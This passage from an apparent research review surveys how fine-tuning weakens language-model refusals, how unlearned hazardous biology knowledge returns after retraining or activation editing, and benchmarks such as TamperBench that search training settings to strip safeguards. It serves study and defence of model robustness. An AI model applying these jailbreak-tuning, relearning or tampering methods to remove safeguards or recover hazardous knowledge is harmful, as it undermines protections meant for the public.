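| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Apart from the ARC column, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after training as before, and Qwen3-4B became much safer. Only the smallest model became more harmful on average.

The two high ARC figures for Qwen are probably mostly measurement error. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the fine-tuned models answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless responses as unsafe. It also marked a response as unsafe when a model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Such replies cannot help anyone commit a crime, so the models had lost the ability to answer rather than the tendency to refuse.

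The choice of requests could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on another of the four collections. Rates were generally higher when the team replaced Llama Guard with the SORRY-Bench judge, which assesses whether the model complied. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates from the two judges often moved in opposite directions during training.

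Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report a severe collapse in safety instead. Fine-tuning all the parameters on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to 75.4% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. With 100 examples from Dolly, the models reached 66.9% and 73.6%. Extra refusal training beforehand, with 256 or 10,000 examples, brought both models to 0%, but the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised their rates to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

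Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and measured similar rates before fine-tuning, which makes a comparison possible.

| | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Parameters trained | LoRA only | All; LoRA for comparison |
| Harmless data | Thousands of task examples; also Alpaca | 100 to 5,000 general instructions |
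| Choice of checkpoint | Highest task accuracy | End of a fixed procedure |
| Harmful requests | 1,840 from four collections | Qi's 330 |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o mini |

The training method explains more of the difference in results than any other factor. After Guo and colleagues trained with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 2.4%, lower than before training, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 4.5%. They used the same requests and judge as in the runs that gave 75.4% and 63.6%. Vishnubhotla's and Wang's teams also measured small changes with LoRA.

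Results still differ among studies that used LoRA. After LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Guo's Llama model reached 44.8%, but the Qwen model reached only 9.1%. Vishnubhotla's team also used thousands of examples and similar LoRA settings, yet their Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 7.8% at the checkpoints they selected. The kind of data may explain the difference, since general instructions teach a model to answer all sorts of requests, while a narrow task may not. However, Alssum's model reached 66.0% after training on GSM8K, which is a narrow task. This counts against that explanation, unless the model's brief safety training made the difference.

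The choice of judge is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 75.4% and 7.8%. GPT-4o mini gave both very high and very low rates in Guo's study, and Llama Guard 3 was also the judge in Alssum's experiment, where the rate was 66.0%. A different judge might still narrow the gap between 44.8% and 7.8%. Chance can't account for these gaps either. Guo's team used only two seeds, but two sets of their results for random Alpaca examples differ by less than four percentage points.

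The choice of requests affects the results more than the similar starting rates suggest. On StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, Guo's original instruction-tuned model responded safely to only 44.8% of requests. Refusal training with 10,000 examples raised this to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then reduced it to 47.0%. The harmless data removed nearly all of the added protection but did not make the model less safe than the original. The original model was not tested after the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether its safety rate on StrongREJECT would also have fallen.

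The age of the model may also matter. He's team had measured only 13.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, using the same number of random Alpaca examples and the same main settings as Guo's full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's refusals might be more fragile than Llama 2's, although in an earlier comparison harmful fine-tuning removed Llama-2's refusals more easily than Llama-3's. The judge, the requests and possibly the prompt template also differed between He's and Guo's experiments. Nobody has yet run both models through the same benign experiment.

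### Whether poor training settings are to blame

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the damage often results from poor optimisation choices and is not inherent to fine-tuning. These choices include how far each update moves the parameters and how many examples each update averages over. If they are right, a careful developer could avoid most of the harm without a special defence.

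Qi and colleagues had already found evidence for this in 2023. When they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with larger updates or smaller batches of examples than the official guidelines recommend, the harmful-response rate was generally higher. They suggested that large, unstable updates move the model further from its safety training.

Guo's full fine-tuning also looks like poor training by ordinary standards. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Random guessing gives 25%. A developer who tested the model's abilities would probably discard both versions. Vishnubhotla's rule of keeping the most accurate checkpoint is meant to exclude such results.

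But refusals also weakened in models that kept most of their abilities. After training on 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than five points on MMLU, while its harmful-response rate rose by more than 56 points. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples, kept an MMLU score of 65.3% but gave harmful responses to 44.8% of requests. Qi's 16.1% harmful-response rate for Llama-2 came from training with the recommended settings. Choosing the checkpoint with the best task accuracy did not always help either. Llama-3.2-1B's harmful-response rate was still 17.1% after training on BoolQ, nearly double its original rate. Better settings reduce the damage in many cases, but good task performance does not guarantee that a model still refuses harmful requests.

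The effect of longer training is especially unclear. Qi's team found that harm fell slightly between one and five passes through Alpaca, and suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests. Lyu's team found that harm rose with more passes. In Fraser's experiment it rose or stayed at its higher level, and in Vishnubhotla's it usually rose and then fell. Vishnubhotla's team say they do not know why refusals recover. Fewer coherent answers could explain some of the fall, but this seems unlikely for models whose accuracy was still improving on tasks that require written reasoning.

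### An explanation based on the final layers

Guo and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognise harmful requests, but that the fine-tuning disturbs the step that turns recognition into refusal. They call this step routing and place it in the last layers of the network.

Their main measurement concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the parameters. For each block of parameters b, they take N harmful requests and calculate gᵢ, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to request i. This gradient shows how the probability would change if the parameters moved slightly. They combine the gradients into a matrix, an estimate of the Fisher information:

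F_b = (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The team calls the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ, the sharpness. It measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. A small step of length α from the original parameters in that direction changes the model's refusal behaviour by roughly ½λα², so when λ is large, even a small update can have a large effect.

In the baseline model, the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, sharpness for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the final layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it rose there by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues infer that refusals break in the last layers, and that a narrow set of directions makes refusals more vulnerable than other abilities.

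This measure is partly tied to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is close to zero when the model gives that refusal a probability close to 1, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to show greater sharpness, whatever made it stop. The location of the increase is more informative, because sharpness continued to fall in the middle layers.

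The team also took internal activations from the model before it was fine-tuned on harmless data and copied them into the fine-tuned model. Replacing the final layer's activation at the start of the answer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But this activation almost completely determines the first word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Copying activations in earlier layers had weaker effects, but these are better evidence because they show that the difference between the two models builds up with depth.

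A simpler test supports the idea that the model has kept something useful. When Guo's team forced answers to begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry", the harmful-response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with the most extra refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with only 256 extra examples. But any language model is likely to continue an apology with a refusal, so the test does not prove that the model recognised the requests as harmful.

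Guo and colleagues offer their account as an alternative to gradient conflict, the idea that a minority of harmless examples push the parameters in directions that undo refusals. To test whether conflict is necessary, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it.

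He's team had found that the safest 100 Alpaca examples left Llama-2 at only 3.8%. This seems to contradict Guo's result, but the two teams ranked the examples differently. Guo's team compared each example only with harmful answers, and the examples it ranked safest gave 52.7%. A second ranking, which it took from another group, gave 66.7%. He's team had already tried a ranking like Guo's first one and got almost the same result, 53.1%. He's team reached 3.8% with a ranking that also took safe answers to the harmful requests into account. Guo's team does not describe testing that version, so the argument against gradient conflict is weaker than it first appears.

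### Restoring refusals

When a model stops refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data, a little safety training easily restores its refusals. In Guo's experiments, ten safety examples brought the rate of compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Zhang's team reported a similar recovery from harmful fine-tuning using a single refusal example.

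Adding refusals during training has had mixed results. Qi's team mixed 250 of them into Alpaca, and the harmful-response rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did not lower it further (22.1%). Alssum and colleagues did better by treating the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. During training on GSM8K, they repeatedly showed the model 250 of its old safety examples and penalised departures from its original outputs on them. The harmful-response rate was 0.5%, compared with 66.0% without this method, but the share of mathematics problems solved fell slightly, from 24.8% to 22.0%.

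### A parallel in image models

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards in image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested eleven methods that suppress content such as nudity or violence in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model. They then trained the protected models on ordinary captioned photographs and compared the share of harmful images before and after. Human checks of 250 of the images largely matched the automatic ratings.

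The methods differed greatly. The team gives each one a robustness score,

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh)),

where Δh is the change in harmfulness after fine-tuning. Scores after full fine-tuning ranged from 0.149 to 0.980. Alam and colleagues describe a general collapse of safety, but by their own formula a model whose harmfulness does not change scores 0.5. Only four of the eleven methods scored below that, which would mean that the other seven models became safer. Either the published formula leaves out a step, or the collapse is less general than they say.

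Some of the patterns resemble those in language models. With LoRA, only two methods scored below 0.5. Captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi did more damage, and six methods averaged below 0.5 after full fine-tuning on them. The team also tested a few of the methods on two newer versions of Stable Diffusion, where the weakest remained weak. The pictures generally matched their prompts at least as well as before, so a developer who checked only quality would not have noticed the change.

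This is a distant conceptual replication, since image models do not refuse requests in words. Most of the eleven methods try to erase a concept from the model, so they are closer to unlearning than to refusal training.

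## Experiments that retrain unlearned models

If a model has truly unlearned something, fine-tuning should have nothing to restore. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that their own unlearning method did not meet this standard, because fine-tuning on hazardous text easily undid it. Later studies tested how little retraining is enough to restore the knowledge, and whether training on texts that don't contain the forgotten facts can also restore it.

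### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the training text. The simplest way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set instead. The loss has no upper limit, so this can go on until the model produces nonsense on every subject. Gradient difference adds a retain term to prevent that. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its loss as

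Loss = −Loss_forget + α · Loss_retain

where α again sets the weight of the retain term. With α = 0, the method is plain gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a gentler relative of gradient ascent. Take a question and its answer from the forget set, and let r be the probability that the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

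(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Making the answer less probable lowers r and therefore the loss. The push is proportional to r^β / (1 + r^β), so it fades as the answer becomes improbable, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing. NPO can still wreck a model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, saw this in their first trials and added a retain term.

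Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. If the preferred answer is a refusal and the other is the correct answer, DPO is a form of refusal training.

Most relearning studies include RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which comes from Li and colleagues. It has a forget term and a retain term, like their example with the "novice" direction, but it pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random noise:

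L = ‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

Here M gives the activations at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and M₀ gives those of the original model. The text x_f comes from the forget set and x_r from the retain set. The vector u is random but fixed, and c sets its length. Once a hazardous term appears in a prompt, the noise affects every later token, and the model writes gibberish.

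The damage also extends to neighbouring subjects. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU raised perplexity roughly 10,000-fold on hazardous texts and 100-fold on texts from the same fields whose content the model should have retained. Perplexity on general text did not change.

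All these methods train the model to change its outputs or activations on the forget set. The model can do that by losing the knowledge, or by keeping it but no longer using it to answer. Retraining can show which happened, as long as the new data don't teach the answers again. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning as a failure if someone can recover much of the accuracy without changing the parameters, or by training on data that share little or no information with the forgotten knowledge.

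### Ten harmless samples

Łucki's team used the open-weight model Zephyr-7B-beta. For RMU, they used the unlearned version that Li's team had released. They trained the NPO version themselves. They also trained a DPO version that refused questions about the hazardous topics, to compare unlearning with refusal training. They then fine-tuned each version on ten samples from the retain set, which for biology consists of harmless research papers. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

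| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After ten harmless samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Share of the lost points regained | 92% | 66% | 80% |

RMU had lowered the model's score from 64.4 to 29.9, a loss of 34.5 points. Retraining raised it to 61.6, recovering 31.7 points, or 92% of the loss. With 1,000 samples from the retain set, all three versions recovered fully. Scores on the general test MMLU fell by less than two points after the ten-sample runs, so the retraining had not damaged the models.

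Ten papers about harmless biology cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology. The test's shortcuts also cannot explain the RMU version's score of 61.6%, because a model that got all 405 guessable questions right and picked at random on the other 868 would score about 49%. The NPO version's 52.7% is only a little above that, so it is weaker evidence that biological knowledge had returned.

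RMU lost more of its effect than refusal training did. The comparison is uneven because the ten retraining samples were multiple-choice questions with answers for the NPO and DPO models, but ordinary text for the RMU model. Practice with the test's format probably helped a model that had learned to refuse such questions. The RMU model recovered more without this practice, which strengthens the evidence against the idea that unlearning protects better than refusal training.

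NPO was the most robust method, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. It also lowered the model's MMLU score more at the outset, from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for the RMU version.

The same team also ran an experiment without retraining. They compared the activations of the original and RMU models on hazardous questions, found the direction in which these differed at each layer, and removed that component from the RMU model's activations as it ran. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The experiment didn't change the RMU model's parameters, so the knowledge must still have been in them.

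### Splitting independent facts into two parts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more retraining without teaching the model the answers. It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Divide them into two parts, T and V.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both parts.
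4. Retrain the unlearned model on T alone.
5. Test it on V.

Retraining on T may also restore access to the facts in V if the unlearning method blocked all the facts in one general way, but it can't restore facts in V that are gone, because nothing in T can replace them. Each experiment used 628 facts in T and 157 in V.

The main result is a ratio:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

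The original model gets the same retraining, so whatever both models gain from practising multiple-choice questions affects both halves of the ratio.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sets of facts from its pretraining. One set was the years of twentieth-century events, and another came from MMLU, which Deeb and Roger divided by subject. For the third, they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a shared skill from WMDP, which left 785 of its 3,260 questions. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case.

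To check whether the unlearning had been too cautious, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the set of years until accuracy on the material it should have preserved fell to 25%. Retraining on T still brought accuracy on V back to a high level.

A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge came back, because the ratio counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions and the unlearned model scores 61.6% after retraining. The recovery rate is 61.6 / 70 = 88%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model has recovered (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 81% of the original model's score above chance. A model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 25 / 70 = 36%. Correcting for guessing does not change the conclusion, but it matters when comparing methods with low recovery rates.

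Chance affects the figures in other ways too. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error at up to 5.5 percentage points. They also tried several training settings and reported the one with the highest accuracy on V, which inflates the result a little. As a rough measure of this inflation, a control model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same treatment, about six points above guessing.

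### Facts added by fine-tuning

For the fourth set of facts, the birthdays, Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years, which no model could know from pretraining or work out. They taught these to the model by fine-tuning, then ran the same test. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100% on these newly learned facts, accuracy after retraining was at most about 35% for those two methods, near the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the facts. The two methods seem to have removed most of what the test can detect.

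An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining did recover the facts, but its dataset included some names more than once with different birthdays. The result reversed after a conference reviewer asked about duplicates and the researchers replaced them.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model relatively superficially, so later training can completely reverse the change. Another possible explanation is that facts from pretraining appeared in many documents and wordings, while each birthday appeared in only a few similar sentences. This experiment covers only one set of fine-tuned facts and doesn't directly support either explanation.

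The test can recover fine-tuned facts that are known to remain in a model. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to suppress the facts. Suppression lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. The low rates in the main experiment are therefore unlikely to have arisen just because the test cannot recover fine-tuned facts. Deeb and Roger caution that a method could still evade the test by hiding each fact in a different place.

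Two popular unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, begin by fine-tuning a model on the material it will later be trained to forget. TOFU uses 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A method that resists relearning on TOFU may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining, the usual source of hazardous knowledge.

### The same unlearned model in four laboratories

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported relearning from loosely related data in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, a few months before Łucki's and Deeb's teams did. Training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to output harmful knowledge about bioweapons. In another case, training on general encyclopaedia text about the Harry Potter books led a model to reproduce passages of the novels that it had supposedly forgotten. They found the effect on three benchmarks and concluded that current methods only suppress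 outputs.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, retrained unlearned models on general web text, which is further from the forgotten subject. They tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, on Zephyr and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On WMDP biology, unlearning lowered Llama 3's score from 71.0% to 10.8% with RMU and 3.0% with LLMU. Retraining raised the scores to 72.0% and 72.7%, respectively.

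These falls look larger than Łucki's partly because Doshi and Stickland counted responses without a usable answer as wrong, so scores could drop below 25%. Some of the later rise came from the models giving usable answers again. LLMU had also damaged the models' general language ability, so training on web text may have repaired that as well as restoring access to blocked knowledge. But a repaired model that lacked the knowledge would score near 25% by guessing, or perhaps 49% by using every shortcut in the test, and these models scored over 70%.

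McKinney, Thudi and colleagues are the most recent of the four teams. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), they retrained Zephyr models for 200 steps on encyclopaedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. All four teams used the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released. The table compares results from three of the teams on WMDP biology.

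| Study | Original | With RMU | Retraining data | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 64.4% | 29.9% | Ten harmless biology samples | 61.6% |
| Doshi and Stickland | 66.3% | 14.6% | General web text | 65.7% |
| McKinney and colleagues | 64.3% | 30.4% | General encyclopaedia text | Original level |

Deeb and Roger tested the same model on their reduced set of questions and recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is closer to direct replication than most of the work on refusals, since the model and the source of the questions are the same and only the retraining differs. However, the four results could all reflect something peculiar to that model. The effect also appears in the Llama 3 models that Doshi's and Deeb's teams unlearned themselves, so it is not confined to one model.

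### When unrelated data fail to bring knowledge back

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) repeated several of Łucki's tests on new variants of RMU. Training on a small number of samples from the forget set, or on related subjects, fully restored the knowledge, but training on unrelated subjects did not. Doshi and Stickland did restore knowledge with unrelated text, but they used far more of it than Łucki's ten samples and often needed about 100 steps for full recovery, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

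Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama 3 by further training the models on either the forget set or unrelated tasks. Training on the forget set undid more of the unlearning than training on school mathematics or simple language tasks. Methods of the NPO type generally kept more of their unlearning than RMU after training on the forget set, but NPO could lose more than RMU after training on unrelated tasks.

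Some of NPO's resistance to retraining may come from the damage it does to the model. When Fan's team asked an NPO model a WMDP question without offering choices, it repeated a meaningless string. An RMU model's answer was also useless, but RMU models did substantially better than NPO models on general tests that require written answers. A badly damaged model may score low after retraining because it can no longer express knowledge it still contains.

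Researchers also disagree about what makes harmless data effective at restoring unlearned material. In tests with the earlier BLUR benchmark, data closer in subject to the forgotten material restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that BLUR trained for one pass through each data set, so larger sets got more training. When Yoon's team gave every set the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery at any point, most of the advantage of related subjects disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

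They suspected that the form of the sentences matters more, and tested this on TOFU. A Llama-2 model unlearned ten invented authors, and the test asked for their full names. One retraining set had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names too, but of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues used

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

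where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. The set about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

The set about different authors restored more of the names than the set about the same authors with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison with gradient ascent, it brought names back after a few updates, while the same-author set brought back none even after long training. This is strong evidence that the retraining uncovered hidden knowledge rather than teaching it afresh, because the forgotten authors' names appear in the questions of the less effective set but not in the more effective set.

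The models learned the TOFU facts through fine-tuning, so sentence form may matter less for knowledge from pretraining, where the data states facts in many forms. The re-analysis of BLUR covers pretraining knowledge, but it shows only that the subject has less effect than the benchmark had suggested. Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning and report that this suppresses relearning from harmless data.

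*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why almost any further training might help restore unlearned knowledge. In its experiments on much smaller networks, fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the parameters almost exactly back along the path that unlearning had taken. It is uncertain whether this also happens in large language models.

### An edit that a provider can reapply

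McKinney's team tested their own method, K-FADE, in the same way as RMU. K-FADE tries to suppress the forget set while changing other outputs as little as possible. Each step moves the parameters θ by

η · G⁻¹ ∇L_F

where ∇L_F is the direction that makes the forget set improbable fastest and η is the size of the step. The matrix G records how strongly a change in the parameters would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions that would disturb those outputs and enlarges it in directions that would not. For a large model G is far too big to compute, so McKinney and colleagues use an approximation that treats each weight matrix separately.

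K-FADE reduced Zephyr's WMDP biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU, and changed the model's responses to 30,000 ordinary instructions a little over half as much as RMU did. But 200 steps of training restored nearly all the biology performance. K-FADE resisted training on encyclopaedia text better than RMU and a third method, ELM, but not training on documents about related subjects. McKinney and colleagues say that none of the three methods withstands fine-tuning and that K-FADE does not protect a model whose parameters are public.

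A company that keeps its model private has another option. It can store the difference between the unlearned and the original parameters and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning:

θ_new = θ_finetuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

This lowered the biology score again, even for models trained directly on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's edit than with the others. It takes almost no extra compute, since the company has already calculated the difference.

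### Methods whose designers report resistance

Several newer methods slow relearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tests one called LOCUS on Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% on WMDP biology before unlearning. After 25 steps of retraining on 100 samples of the target material, the LOCUS model scored 44.5%, while a model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 61.0%. After 100 steps, the scores were 58.4% and 64.5%. The gap had shrunk from 16.5 points to about 6, so a test that stopped at 25 steps would have made LOCUS look much more resistant to relearning.

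*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports slower relearning than with gradient ascent or NPO, though the model still relearned faster than one that never trained on the forget set. A model that never trained on the forget set is the right baseline, but the experiment used TOFU, whose facts are learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Other results look stronger. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combines NPO with BECON and tests the combination on Zephyr. After retraining on 60 samples from the forget set, the model unlearned with NPO alone reached 63% accuracy on WMDP biology, nearly the original level, while the model that also used BECON reached only 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that most methods alter the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores, and proposes altering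 the minor ones instead. This led to significantly less recovery than existing methods in tests of knowledge from pretraining, including WMDP and a set of dated events like Deeb and Roger's. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that reduced recovery after harmful and benign fine-tuning, including when the retraining could change every parameter.

Some tests provide little evidence about hazardous knowledge. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports accuracy below 40% after five passes of retraining, compared with about 50% for other methods. Guessing gives about 35% on that test, which leaves little room to show a difference. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report strong resistance,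 but their method suppresses toxic language in GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models are small, and toxic language may be easier to remove than factual knowledge. *BLADE* (2026) reports that retraining on the forget set weakened both its own method and a competitor.

The evidence that the 2026 methods resist retraining comes from the teams that proposed them. Each team chose its own amount of retraining, and the LOCUS figures show how much the results can depend on that choice. A fairer comparison would be to run Deeb and Roger's test on the released models, increasing the amount of retraining until the scores stop rising.

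A few older designs have been tested more. Fan and colleagues found that explicit protection against retraining generally helped, for example in two extensions of NPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM. But Fan had worked on the first and Wang on the second, so their tests of these methods were not independent. In an independent test of RMU+LAT, which trains RMU against disturbances to the model's activations, they found no consistent improvement over plain RMU.

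*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), from another group, reports that retraining on part of the forget set undid plain NPO after more than 100 steps and caused a "catastrophic collapse" in the NPO+SAM model. The experiment used news articles from MUSE, while Fan's used WMDP, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

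## Standardised tests across many models

Guo's and Vishnubhotla's teams reached opposite conclusions about harmless data, and their experiments differed in almost every respect, so it is hard to tell why. Papers that propose defences are even harder to compare. *TamperBench* lists three common safety tests and four well-known defence papers, and no test appears in more than one of the papers. It also cites a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, a co-author of *TamperBench*. According to the review, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred steps.

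A shared protocol puts every model through the same tests, so a different judge or set of requests can't explain a difference in scores. It can also try many training settings on each model. A model that withstands one setting may fail under a slightly different one, so a team that tries only one can't tell whether the model is robust or the setting was poor. The protocol also needs to test general ability, so that the search doesn't select settings that badly damage the model.

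### How TamperBench works

A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI built TamperBench to test refusals in open-weight models. It covers 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are the base and post-trained versions of eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist attacks.

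The team tampered with each model in nine ways:

- harmful fine-tuning of all parameters, with LoRA, and on examples translated into French;
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which is harmful fine-tuning on examples that also contain a jailbreak;
- benign fine-tuning on passages from books, of all parameters and with LoRA;
- an embedding attack, which leaves the parameters alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt.

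The team ran 40 trials per model for each kind of attack except the embedding attack, or 6,720 training runs in total. A search program chose the settings for each trial using the results of earlier ones. The embedding attack had fixed settings because each run used seven to eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning run.

The harm score comes from StrongREJECT. A judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing its answer is, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The team measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question. If sᵢ is the harm score in trial i, uᵢ the MMLU-Pro accuracy, and u₀ the accuracy before tampering, the result for a model and a kind of tampering is

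result = max sᵢ, over trials with uᵢ ≥ 0.9 · u₀

A model that answered 50% of the questions correctly before must therefore still answer at least 45%.

### Results for refusals

For all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a harm score above 0.74 within this limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores depend on the evaluator. With a different StrongREJECT evaluator, the average score over malicious tampering for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.76 instead of 0.85.

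One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful, averaging 0.84 across the models. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with all parameters and 0.81 with LoRA, so jailbreak-tuning adds little once someone has searched for good settings. Benign fine-tuning did much less harm, averaging 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct even though the team had searched for the most damaging settings.

The limit on lost ability greatly affected some results. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Random guessing would score 10%.

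MMLU-Pro scores are a reasonable stand-in for several other abilities. When they fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Staying within the limit therefore doesn't show whether an altered model has kept the skills that matter most for biological misuse.

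Different measures of safety agree only moderately, so one test's ranking of models may not hold on another. Across 48 combinations of model and tampering, the team calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that the changes rank in the same order on both tests and 0 means no relationship. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.71 with JailbreakBench (another set of harmful requests), 0.66 with the questions from FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit, and 0.54 with the usage-policy test that Qi's team devised. Squaring these correlations shows that StrongREJECT accounts for at most about half of the variation in the other tests' rankings.

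### The worst of many trials

Suppose that a randomly chosen setting removes a model's refusals 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 40 independent trials succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

This model looks robust in the average trial but fragile in the worst of 40. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a similar gap for another kind of tampering. On a defended model, a single random setting worked for 4% of harmful requests, while at least one of 96 settings worked for 96% of them.

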